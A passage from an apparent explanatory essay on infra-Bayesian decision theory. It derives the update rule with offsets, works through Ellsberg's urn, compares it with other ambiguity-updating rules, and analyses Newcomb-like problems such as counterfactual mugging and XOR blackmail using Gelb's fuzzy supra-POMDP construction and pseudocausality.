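The update rule follows from asking what the agent can still change. Let E be the observed event, *f* the rewards for outcomes inside E, and *g* the rewards for outcomes outside it. Before the observation, an a-measure (*m*, *b*) values the whole plan at

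*m*(*f* on E) + *m*(*g* outside E) + *b*.

Once E has happened, the agent can influence only the first term. The second is now a constant, so it belongs with the offset. This gives a rule with three steps:

1. Restrict each measure to E, without rescaling it.
2. Add *m*(*g* outside E), the expected reward from the excluded outcomes, to its offset.
3. Renormalise the whole set. Subtract one common number from all the offsets, then divide all the measures and offsets by another, so that the constants 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1 again.

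Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the rule in this form for finitely many outcomes. In terms of V, it is a single formula. Writing V(*f*, *g*) for the value of receiving *f* inside E and *g* outside it, the updated value is

V(*f* | E) = [V(*f*, *g*) − V(0, *g*)] / [V(1, *g*) − V(0, *g*)].

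Dynamic consistency follows directly from the formula, which subtracts one number from the plan's value before the observation and divides the result by a positive number. Neither number depends on *f*, so if two plans give the same rewards outside E, the one that was better before the observation is still better afterwards.

### The urn again

When yellow pays 1, the distribution that gives black probability *x* keeps a weight of 1/3 on red and *x* on black. Its offset is 2/3 − *x*, the probability of yellow times its reward.

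| Balls in the urn besides the 30 red | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 black, 30 yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

After the draw, the worst-case values are still 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black. Renormalisation changes nothing, because the constant 0 already has a worst-case value of 0 and the constant 1 has a value of 1 in every row. The agent bets on black, as it had planned.

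Each value changes linearly with *x*, so its minimum is always at one end of the range and the middle row was not needed. In general, restricting measures and adding to offsets preserve this linearity, so a program has to store only the corners of the set, as Aryal and colleagues' program does.

Now suppose yellow pays 0. Before the draw, the red plan is worth 1/3, and the black plan is worth 0 because there may be no black balls. After "not yellow", the weights are the same as in the table but all the offsets are 0. The constant 1 has a worst-case value of 1/3, so renormalisation multiplies everything by 3. A bet on red is then worth 1 and a bet on black 0. The value of 1 means that, in the worst case for the plan as a whole, a bet on red is as good as a certain reward of 1 after this announcement, even though the agent is not sure the ball is red.

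If yellow pays some amount *y* between 0 and 1, the black plan has a worst-case value of 2*y*/3 beforehand and the red plan one of 1/3, so the preference changes at *y* = 1/2:

| Reward for yellow | Black plan beforehand | Red plan beforehand | Updated value of black | Updated value of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
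| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Updating every distribution by Bayes' rule would give 0 for black and 1/3 for red in every row.

The first and last rows match the preferences Ellsberg made famous. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single distribution justifies both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite.

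The row for *y* = 1/2 shows why the theory needs more than credal sets. Suppose the agent could also take a certain 0.6 after "not yellow". Before the draw, a plan to do so is worth 0.2 + 1/3, or about 0.533, in the worst case, and a plan to take a certain 1 is worth 2/3. Dividing the first value by the second gives the updated value of a certain 0.6, which is 0.8. Every probability distribution values a certain 0.6 at 0.6, so no set of distributions could give this result. An agent that starts with a credal set will in general have something more complicated than a credal set after its first observation.

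### The agent's plan for the other case

In the urn example, the rules of the game fix the reward for yellow, but in other problems the reward in the excluded case often also depends on what the agent would have done there. Appel and Kosoy introduced the offset with such an example, in which the agent sees a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

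After tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does not lower the reward in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, ordinary updating leaves it without a preference, because both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2 and each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But tails would have contributed an expected 0.5 in COPY and only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts added as offsets, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The agent therefore says "tails", because its worst case is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

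If the agent had planned to say "heads" after tails, the offset in COPY would be 0. Saying "heads" after heads would be worth 0.5 and 0.25, and saying "tails" would be worth 0 and 0.75, so "heads" would be the better answer. The update keeps an agent consistent with the rest of its plan, but it doesn't correct a bad plan. The agent has to find a good policy for all cases together, and the offsets then let it carry out that policy one decision at a time.

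### A single distribution gives Bayes' rule

If an infradistribution contains only one probability distribution μ, the values in the formula are ordinary expectations, and an expectation splits into a part from inside E and a part from outside it:

- V(*f*, *g*) = μ(*f* on E) + μ(*g* outside E)
- V(0, *g*) = μ(*g* outside E)
- V(1, *g*) = μ(E) + μ(*g* outside E)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves μ(*f* on E), and subtracting it from the third leaves μ(E). The updated value is therefore

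V(*f* | E) = μ(*f* on E) / μ(E),

which is the expected reward under Bayes' rule. The rewards *g* have cancelled, whatever they were. If the agent knew that the urn held 30 balls of each colour, "not yellow" would leave red and black with probability 1/2 each, whether yellow paid 0 or 1.

The cancellation fails for larger sets because a minimum does not split in this way. The distribution that is worst for the whole plan may not be the worst inside E, and changing *g* can change which distribution is worst overall. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice rules this out with the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two plans give the same rewards outside E, the preference between them must not depend on what those rewards are. Pires (2002) explains in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* that this principle makes it possible to derive an agent's preferences after E from its preferences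 before E. Ellsberg's typical chooser violates the principle, and so does any agent that values the urn by its worst case.

Like Bayes' rule, the new rule gives the same result whether one updates on two observations in turn or on both at once, as long as the rewards for excluded outcomes stay the same.

### How the weights of hypotheses change

An agent with a prior over several infradistributions values a plan at the weighted average of their worst-case values. In one of the 2020 posts, Appel proved a counterpart of Bayes' theorem for such an agent. For each hypothesis *i*, define what is at stake in the observation as

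Sᵢ = Vᵢ(1, *g*) − Vᵢ(0, *g*),

the difference that it makes to the guaranteed value whether the agent gets 1 or 0 after E. For a single distribution, Sᵢ is simply the probability of E. The theorem says that the agent can update each hypothesis separately, multiply its prior weight by Sᵢ, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The proof uses the update formula, under which Vᵢ(*f*, *g*) − Vᵢ(0, *g*) equals Sᵢ times the updated value Vᵢ(*f* | E). Averaging both sides over the prior and dividing by the average of the Sᵢ shows that the update of the whole mixture equals the reweighted average.

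Suppose the agent gives equal prior weight to the hypotheses that the urn is Ellsberg's and that it is a known urn with 30 balls of each colour. If yellow pays 1, the stakes are 1 for Ellsberg's urn and 2/3 for the known urn, so after the announcement "not yellow" their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A bet on black is now worth 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6, and a bet on red is worth 0.4. If yellow pays 0, the stakes are 1/3 and 2/3, and the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. The same announcement raises the weight of Ellsberg's urn in the first game and lowers it in the second. The stake Sᵢ takes the place of a likelihood, but it measures how much the agent's guarantee depends on what happens after E.

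A hypothesis can even lose all its weight after an observation that does not contradict it. This happens to a third hypothesis, under which nothing is known about the colours of any of the 90 balls, if yellow pays 0. The worst case is then that every ball is yellow, so no reward after "not yellow" can improve the guarantee. The stake is therefore 0, and the hypothesis drops out. If it were the agent's only hypothesis, the formula would require a division by zero, just as Bayes' rule does after an observation with probability zero. Appel welcomes the hypothesis dropping out, because the decision then depends on the hypotheses under which the agent's choice still matters.

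### Older answers to the same problem

Worst-case choice over a set of distributions is much older than infra-Bayesianism. Abraham Wald used it in 1950. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences and called it *maxmin expected utility*. Their theory covered a single choice, and economists and statisticians have since proposed several ways to update the set of distributions.

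The most common update rule is the one that failed in the urn, *full Bayesian updating*, as economists call it. Pires derived it from axioms. The central axiom is that if an agent who has learned E is indifferent between a bet and a certain payment, it must also have been indifferent beforehand between that payment and a plan that gives the bet if E occurs and the payment otherwise. In the urn, a bet on red is worth 1/3 under this rule after the agent learns "not yellow". Beforehand, a plan that pays 1 on red, 0 on black and 1/3 on yellow also has a worst-case value of 1/3. The rule therefore gives the right value for a bet if the agent receives that same value in the excluded case, but in Ellsberg's urn the agent receives a different amount.

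Peter Walley's theory of *lower previsions*, a standard foundation for imprecise probability, uses the same condition. A lower prevision is the highest price an agent will pay for a gamble, and corresponds to the gamble's worst-case value over a credal set. The conditional price given E is the price at which a purchase that is refunded if E does not occur has a worst-case gain of zero over that set.

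Pires defends full Bayesian updating as suitably conservative, since a cautious agent should discard a distribution only if it is sure that the distribution is false. Pires concedes that the rule can seem extreme, because it treats distributions under which the observation was very unlikely the same as the others. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) weakens Pires's condition further, and notes that models of this kind typically violate dynamic consistency, despite its appeal.

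Full Bayesian updating can also make an agent less certain whatever it observes, an effect called *dilation*. Suppose that someone flips a fair coin and, independently, a second coin of unknown bias, and announces only whether they match. The agent has a ticket that pays 1 if the fair coin shows heads, so before the announcement the ticket is worth exactly 1/2. If the second coin lands heads with probability *q*, the chance that the fair coin shows heads is *q* after "match" and 1 − *q* after "no match". Since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, the ticket's worst-case value drops to 0 after either announcement. The agent would then sell the ticket for 0.1, although it had valued it at 0.5 and knew beforehand that it would hear one of the two announcements.

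An infra-Bayesian agent that plans to keep the ticket in both cases does not sell. After "match", keeping the ticket preserves a plan worth 0.5, whereas selling would leave the agent with 0.1 if the coins match and the ticket if they do not, for a worst case of 0.05. Here too, though, the update does not lead an agent to a good plan if it starts with a bad one. An agent that expected to sell after "no match" would also sell after "match", because its worst case would be 0.1 if it sold and 0.05 if it kept the ticket.

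In 1993 Gilboa and Schmeidler studied rules that are much closer to the infra-Bayesian one. As Pires describes them, each rule fixes some reward *h* for the outcomes outside E, and the agent ranks its options inside E as it would have ranked them beforehand if they all gave *h* outside E. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting *h* to the best possible prize. They considered this suitably pessimistic because the agent is then disappointed that E occurred. They showed that this choice is equivalent to keeping only the distributions that gave E the highest probability and updating those by Bayes' rule.

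In the urn, this *maximum likelihood* rule keeps only the distribution with 60 black balls, so black is worth 2/3 and red 1/3. These match the infra-Bayesian values when yellow pays 1, because 1 is the best prize. When yellow pays 0, the maximum likelihood rule makes the agent switch from its planned bet on red to a bet on black. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids both reversals by setting *h* to what the agent would have received if the ball had been yellow.

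In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restricted the sets that an agent may start with. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) summarises their result that full Bayesian updating is dynamically consistent if the initial set is *rectangular*. Roughly, this means one can build the set by combining any of its probabilities for the next observation with any of its probabilities for what follows.

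Ellsberg's set is not rectangular. The chance of "not yellow" and the chance of red given "not yellow" each range from 1/3 to 1, but they move together so that their product is always 1/3. A rectangular set must allow every combination of the two. Pairing 1 with 1 makes the ball certain to be red, while pairing 1/3 with 1/3 gives red a chance of only 1/9. With this larger set, the black plan is worth 0 beforehand and the red plan is worth 1/3. The agent chooses red and keeps to it, but to be consistent it has given up the only solid fact it had, that 30 of the 90 balls are red. The 2014 note adds that in games with several players, no such restriction can work in general if the players must share the same beliefs about a third player and treat their opponents' strategies as independent.

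Hanany and Klibanoff kept the Ellsberg preferences and looked for consistent rules that apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions. They found that such rules exist, but the choice of distributions must depend on the decision problem. A version of their argument works for this urn. Suppose that after "not yellow" the agent may also take a guaranteed 0.6. The best plan beforehand is still to bet on black if yellow pays 1 and on red if yellow pays 0. No single selection of urns works for both games, because after the announcement the agent must keep only urns with at least 45 black balls to prefer black to the guaranteed 0.6, and only urns with at most 20 to prefer red.

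| Rule | Bet after "not yellow" if yellow pays 1 | Bet after "not yellow" if yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan before the draw | black | red |
| Full Bayesian updating | red | red |
| Maximum likelihood | black | black |
| Full Bayesian updating with a rectangular set | red | red |
| Hanany and Klibanoff | black | red |
| Infra-Bayesian updating | black | red |

Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, the infra-Bayesian rule discards no distribution and depends only on the rewards outside E, not on which options are available inside it. It also preserves the ranking of all plans that agree outside E, whereas Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the best plan stay best. They showed that many stronger requirements cannot be met if the updated beliefs must again be a set of distributions. Infra-Bayesianism drops that condition, which is why the certain reward of 0.6 could have a value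 of 0.8.

In 2022, Kosoy acknowledged on AXRP that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent update rule, though they stated it in terms of preference orderings over policies, so the rule is not the main novelty. Kosoy and Appel added the description in terms of a-measures and concave functions, which makes it possible to calculate with the rule. Kosoy also counted the link to reinforcement learning and the application to problems with a predictor as new.

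### Should beliefs depend on rewards?

Two agents begin with the same credal set for Ellsberg's urn. The first has been promised 1 if the ball drawn is yellow, and the second has been promised nothing. Both then learn that the ball is not yellow and choose between betting on red and betting on black. The first bets on black and the second on red. If an update is supposed to reflect what the evidence shows about the ball, this looks like a mistake, because a promise that can no longer pay out is not evidence about the ball's colour.

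Economists use the term *consequentialism* for the opposing principle that preferences after E should depend only on what can still happen inside E. Pires assumes it. *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) also gives an update rule that satisfies it and lets agents reason backwards from the last decision. The drawback is that these agents may care about when they learn something even if they can't act on it.

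Hanany and Klibanoff's version of the urn shows that anyone with Ellsberg's preferences must give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Once the drawn ball is known to be "not yellow", the two games are identical, so a consequentialist must make the same bet in both. But with Ellsberg's preferences, the best plans beforehand differ. A Bayesian doesn't face this choice, because assigning a definite probability to black rules out Ellsberg's preferences.

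For an agent that wants a guarantee on its total reward, consequentialism is the right thing to give up. The guarantee of 2/3 in the first game holds because fewer black balls means more yellow ones, and an agent that forgets about the yellow ones loses it. But the objection is correct that an updated infradistribution isn't simply a belief about the ball. Full Bayesian updating gives the informative answer to how likely black is after "not yellow", which is between 0 and 2/3. The infra-Bayesian update has the narrower purpose of continuing a plan for a particular set of rewards. An agent whose goals might change would have to keep its original credal set and its record of observations, because the updated set may lack information it needs for a different goal.

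Kosoy has partly answered the question of how to interpret such an object as a description of the world. A credal set expresses a definite property, which the true distribution either has or lacks. Kosoy suggested reading more general infradistributions as fuzzy properties, which a distribution can have to varying degrees, with a guarantee that varies accordingly. This interpretation gives the scales and offsets a meaning, but they still depend on the agent's rewards.

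Computing the offsets can also be difficult in practice, because the agent has to know what its policy would have earned in every case it has ruled out, under every a-measure it keeps. In an urn with three colours this takes one multiplication. For an agent with a long history of observations, it could be as hard as planning for all the histories it has ruled out.

The update rule may matter less than its place in the 2020 posts suggests. When a reader wrote that the theory's guarantees depend on a good update rule, Kosoy was not sure that this was right. Kosoy replied that an update rule is nice to have, but that in practice good learning algorithms seem more important, and that it is still unclear how general infradistributions need to be. Work on learning had so far pointed towards hypotheses even simpler than arbitrary credal sets. The policy that learned the infra-bandits fits this view,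 since it kept only an average loss for each action and never updated an infradistribution.

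## Newcomb's problem and other problems with a predictor

The infra-Bayesian update keeps an agent to the plan it made before it observed anything. The plan matters even more when somebody can predict it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, again called Omega, put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

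*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick saw two seemingly valid ways to reason about this. If the agent takes both boxes, Omega has most likely predicted it, so box B is empty and the agent leaves with $1,000. But Omega has already filled box B or left it empty, and in either case taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only box B.

*Causal decision theory* recommends the action that causes the best results, and so recommends two-boxing. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the highest expected reward, given the evidence that taking it provides, and so recommends one-boxing.

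### What an ordinary environment cannot express

An environment specifies the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. In the simplest version of Newcomb's problem, Omega is always right and the agent sees the contents of box B only after choosing. The agent can then observe only that one-boxing yields a million and two-boxing yields a thousand. This is an ordinary environment, and a classical agent can learn it.

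In *counterfactual mugging*, Omega flips a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. When the coin lands tails, an agent that would have paid and one that would have refused have the same history, because neither has had to decide about the $100. An ordinary environment must therefore treat them alike, but Omega pays only the first.

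A *Newcombian problem* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation from the observations so far and the agent's whole policy. When an agent randomises, the next observation can therefore depend on the probability the agent gave to each action. In an ordinary environment, the observation can depend on the action drawn, but not on these probabilities.

### Learners that settle on two boxes

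*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how standard learning algorithms behave when rewards depend on the policy. In one example, a self-driving car switches at random between careful and aggressive driving, and this trial may favour careful driving. But once other drivers know that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take longer than the trial suggested.

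Bell and colleagues studied *value-based* algorithms, in which the agent estimates the reward that each action brings, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. They proved that such an agent can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, provided that its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on and that it follows them more and more reliably. A policy is ratifiable if each action it takes is a best action for an agent that follows that policy. If some other action earned more, the agent would eventually estimate a higher reward for it and move away from the policy.

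In their version of Newcomb's problem, box A is worth 5 and box B is worth 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, then box B is full with probability *p*. One-boxing earns 10*p* on average and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5, so two-boxing looks better by 5 whatever *p* is. The average reward of the whole policy, however, is

10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. The only ratifiable policy is always to two-box, and it earns 5 instead of 10. An agent that started out one-boxing almost every time would find that its rare experiments with two boxes earned nearly 15. It would take both boxes more and more often, and box B would be full less and less often.

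The result depends on continued experimenting. An agent that stops trying two boxes early enough can go on one-boxing, because it never learns what taking both would earn. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent settles. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he predicts the agent will be. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. An agent that goes to its top-rated city except for occasional experiments never mixes evenly, so it never settles.

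Bell and colleagues add that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Such a version is an ordinary decision process. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, because someone who has read a program's source code may know its probabilities without knowing its random draws.

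### Murphy guesses the policy

Infra-Bayesianism can describe a Newcombian problem without giving the environment access to the policy. Brittany Gelb set out the construction in December 2025 in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the last part of the introductory series. It assumes deterministic policies, and the agent faces the same problem again and again in separate episodes. Each episode runs as follows:

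1. Murphy picks a guess about the agent's policy for the episode. Any guess is allowed.
2. The state records this guess and the observations so far.
3. While the agent's actions agree with the guess, each observation has the probability that the Newcombian problem gives it for the guessed policy.
4. If an action contradicts the guess, the probability of that branch disappears.
5. At the end of the episode, Murphy picks a new guess.

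Step 4 needs an object more general than a probability distribution. A *contribution* gives weights to outcomes that add up to at most 1, and Gelb interprets the missing weight as the probability of a logical contradiction. The expected loss is still the sum of the losses multiplied by their weights, so the missing weight adds no loss. In terms of rewards, a contribution with total weight *t* is an a-measure with an offset of 1 − *t*, so a contradiction counts as the best possible reward.

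The agent's hypothesis is a law built from sets of contributions, and the agent again judges a policy by its largest expected loss. Gelb calls this model a *fuzzy supra-POMDP*. It resembles the infra-POMDPs described earlier, except that the probabilities in some transitions sum to less than one.

Murphy wants the loss to be large and gains nothing from a contradiction, so Murphy has a reason to avoid guesses that the agent will contradict. The agent can use this by acting so that bad outcomes are contradictory. After the guess, each step depends only on the agent's actions, as in an ordinary environment, so the dependence on the policy comes from Murphy's choice of guess.

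In 2020, Appel and Kosoy used an earlier form of this idea called the *Nirvana trick*. It sends an agent that contradicts the guess to an imaginary state of infinite reward, called Nirvana, which Murphy always avoids. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an informal introduction to the theory, explains the trick with a table that has a row for each policy and a column for each guess. The contradictory entries are infinite, so they are never the smallest in their row. Contributions make the imaginary state unnecessary.

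A reader of Gelb's post noted that contributions correspond to the weighted probability measures studied by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung, and asked whether the decision rules were also the same. The rules differ because Halpern and Leung minimise the largest weighted regret over the set, while Gelb minimises the largest weighted loss. A commenter argued in reply that minimising the largest regret works poorly with learning, because the corresponding guarantees would require far too much data once actions affect later states.

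### Newcomb's problem, blackmail and a coin flip

In Newcomb's problem, Gelb sets the loss at 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and at 1 for receiving $1,000. If the agent one-boxes, the loss is 0 whether Murphy guesses correctly, which fills box B, or guesses "two boxes", which the agent's choice contradicts. If the agent two-boxes, the guess "one box" leads to a contradiction and a loss of 0, while the correct guess leaves box B empty and leads to a loss of 1. The worst-case loss is therefore 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

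The agent never receives the $1,001,000 that a two-boxer hopes for, which is a full box B plus the $1,000. That would require Murphy to guess "one box" and the agent to take two, which is a contradiction in this model. A learning agent that has this law in its hypothesis class and achieves low regret on it must one-box in nearly every episode.

*XOR blackmail* is a problem in which evidential reasoning does badly. A house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. The blackmailer writes a letter stating that exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if the statement is true.

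An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99 percent of the time. An owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites. With losses of 0.001 for paying $1,000 and 1 for the termite damage, the expected losses are:

- for paying, 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099
- for refusing, 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The policy of paying doesn't change the chance of termites and costs an extra $990 on average. Evidential decision theory still recommends paying once the letter has arrived, because paying is then evidence that the house has no termites. Causal decision theory recommends refusing. A learner that rated each action by its average result after a letter would also learn to pay, because paying always costs $1,000 and refusing always coincides with $1,000,000 of damage.

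The infra-Bayesian agent must also consider Murphy's wrong guesses. If the agent pays and Murphy guesses that it refuses, there is no letter and no loss 99 percent of the time, and the other 1 percent ends in a contradiction. The expected loss is 0, less than the 0.01099 from the correct guess. If the agent refuses and Murphy guesses that it pays, the letter arrives 99 percent of the time and leads to a contradiction. The other 1 percent brings termites without a letter, for an expected loss of 0.01. The agent refuses because its worst-case expected loss is 0.01 if it refuses and 0.01099 if it pays.

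In counterfactual mugging, Gelb scales the losses so that receiving $10,000 has a loss of 0 and paying $100 has a loss of 1. Receiving nothing then has a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. The policy of paying has a loss of 1 after heads and 0 after tails, for an average of 0.5. The policy of refusing has a loss of about 0.990 either way. The policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, while refusing earns nothing.

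Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, because an agent that has already seen heads can only lose $100 by paying. *Updateless decision theory* recommends following the policy that looked best before any observation, so it recommends paying. The infra-Bayesian agent also pays, as its worst cases show:

| Problem | Policy | Loss if Murphy guesses right | Loss if Murphy guesses wrong | Worst case |
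|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| XOR blackmail | pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |

In every row, a wrong guess gives Murphy no more than the right one. The worst case is therefore the loss that the agent would really suffer against a perfect predictor, and the agent picks the policy that is best in fact. The theories compare as follows:

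| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | one-box | one-box | one-box |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |

The last two columns are correct only if the best choice is the one the best policy prescribes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees with this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of updateless decision theory. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, Schwarz holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though nearly all one-boxers leave rich and most two-boxers do not. On this view, Omega rewards irrational people, and their wealth does not make their choice rational. Regret in learning theory compares whole policies by their results,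 so a theory built on it starts from the opposite view.

### When the agent can see into the box

With transparent boxes, the agent sees whether box B is full before it chooses, so its policy has to cover both cases. One also has to specify whether Omega predicts the agent's choice when box B is full or when it is empty.

Suppose first that Omega leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. The best policy is to one-box if box B is empty and two-box if it is full. An agent with this policy always finds box B full and leaves with $1,001,000. The infra-Bayesian agent also chooses this policy. If Murphy guesses that the agent would two-box on seeing box B empty, the agent finds box B empty and takes only that box, which contradicts the guess.

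Now suppose that Omega fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing the box full. The best policies one-box at a full box and earn $1,000,000. But Murphy can guess that the agent would two-box at a full box. Box B is then empty, so the agent never faces a full box and cannot contradict the guess. With losses of 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing, the wrong guess raises the loss of these policies from 0 to 0.999 or 1.

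The agent can protect itself only by taking both boxes when box B is empty, which limits its loss to 0.999. Its choice when box B is full doesn't affect its worst case. Under the law, an agent can therefore have low regret and still take both boxes when box B is full. If it does, the real Omega leaves box B empty in every episode, and the agent earns $1,000 each time.

Gelb separates these cases with a condition called *pseudocausality*. A Newcombian problem satisfies it if there is a best policy π* such that every policy is also best if it can only produce histories in which all actions agree with π*. In other words, a worse policy must sometimes reach a situation in which it acts differently from π*.

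In XOR blackmail, an owner who would pay gets the letter 99 percent of the time and departs from the best policy by paying. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that would refuse to pay gets the chance to refuse after half of the flips. But in the last version of the transparent problem, an agent that always takes both boxes never sees a full box B, so everything it does agrees with the policy "one-box if full, two-box if empty". It still earns a thousand dollars, while that policy earns a million.

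If a problem is pseudocausal, then as the agent becomes more patient, the smallest worst-case loss under the law approaches the smallest loss possible in the problem itself. Gelb's theorem also guarantees that any family of policies that becomes optimal under the law becomes optimal in the problem. The proof has two parts:

- Murphy can always guess correctly, so the worst-case loss of a policy is never below its real loss.
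- Suppose that the agent follows π* in every episode. By pseudocausality, any guess that would raise the loss above its proper level must lead to a contradiction with some probability. Let *a* < 1 be the largest share of the probability that can survive such a guess. If Murphy makes *m* such guesses, at most *aᵐ* of the probability survives, so the total loss is at most *aᵐ*. If *m* is small, these episodes carry little weight for a patient agent.

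For example, if *a* is 0.99 and the discount factor per episode is 0.99999, Murphy can raise the total loss by at most about 0.005. Murphy gains little from about 500 bad guesses because they make up only half a percent of the total weight, and with many more than that, almost none of the probability remains.

### What a little noise changes

Suppose that when Omega predicts that the agent would two-box at a full box, it still fills box B by mistake with probability ε. If Murphy wrongly guesses that the agent would two-box, the agent now occasionally sees a full box and exposes the error by one-boxing. With the original Nirvana trick, any chance of an infinite reward makes the expected reward infinite, so Murphy has to guess correctly.

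With contributions, a contradiction removes only the probability of the branch where it happens, so the agent needs many episodes. Gelb shows this by adding $1,001,000 as the best outcome, which has a loss of 0. A loss of 0.001 then corresponds to $1,000,000 and one of 0.999 to $1,000. In a single episode, the agent gains nothing in its worst case by one-boxing at a full box. Over *n* episodes, if Murphy always guesses wrongly, only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the probability survives. The best mix of right and wrong guesses for Murphy gives these average losses per episode when ε is 0.01:

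| Number of episodes | One-box if full, two-box if empty | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.989 |

The first policy's loss eventually approaches 0.001, the actual loss of an agent that always receives the million. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a mistake is therefore enough to make the problem pseudocausal, but the agent has to care about hundreds of future episodes before its worst-case loss comes close to its actual loss.

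Kosoy leans towards the view that we should not expect an agent to succeed in the noiseless version. To succeed, the agent must follow a plan for an observation that is impossible under its hypothesis. But a learning agent that makes such an observation should discard the hypothesis and act on the others. When a reader replied that learning agents should manage to solve such problems anyway, Kosoy answered that there is probably an impossibility theorem to be found.

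Restrictions like this are common in decision theory, because for any theory one can invent a problem that rewards everyone except its followers. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* recounts Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a fairness condition should exclude these contrived problems and otherwise be as general as possible. Kosoy proposes pseudocausality as part of that condition. Pseudocausality is convenient for infra-Bayesianism because it excludes exactly the example that the theory gets wrong, but the argument from learning gives it some independent support.

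The boundary also depends on the version of the theory. In *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a later variant whose hypotheses describe the world without giving the agent a special place in it, Kosoy expects the agent to one-box in a repeated version of the noiseless problem. It would still differ from an updateless agent on some other problems. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons before it plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills box B only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes, but the physicalist agent might two-box because it does not regard the hypothetical agent that pressed the other button as itself.

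### A simulated agent with an imperfect predictor

Aryal and colleagues programmed an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to one-box. Unlike Gelb's agent, this one can randomise. It picks from a list of policies, each with its own probability *p* of one-boxing.

The predictor has an accuracy *a* between 0.5 and 1. It reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

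*q* = *p*(2*a* − 1) + (1 − *a*).

At an accuracy of 1 this is simply *p*, and at 0.5 it is 1/2 whatever the agent does. The opaque box contributes 10*q* to the expected reward, and the transparent box contributes 1 whenever the agent takes it, which has probability 1 − *p*. The total is

10*q* + (1 − *p*) = (20*a* − 11)*p* + 11 − 10*a*.

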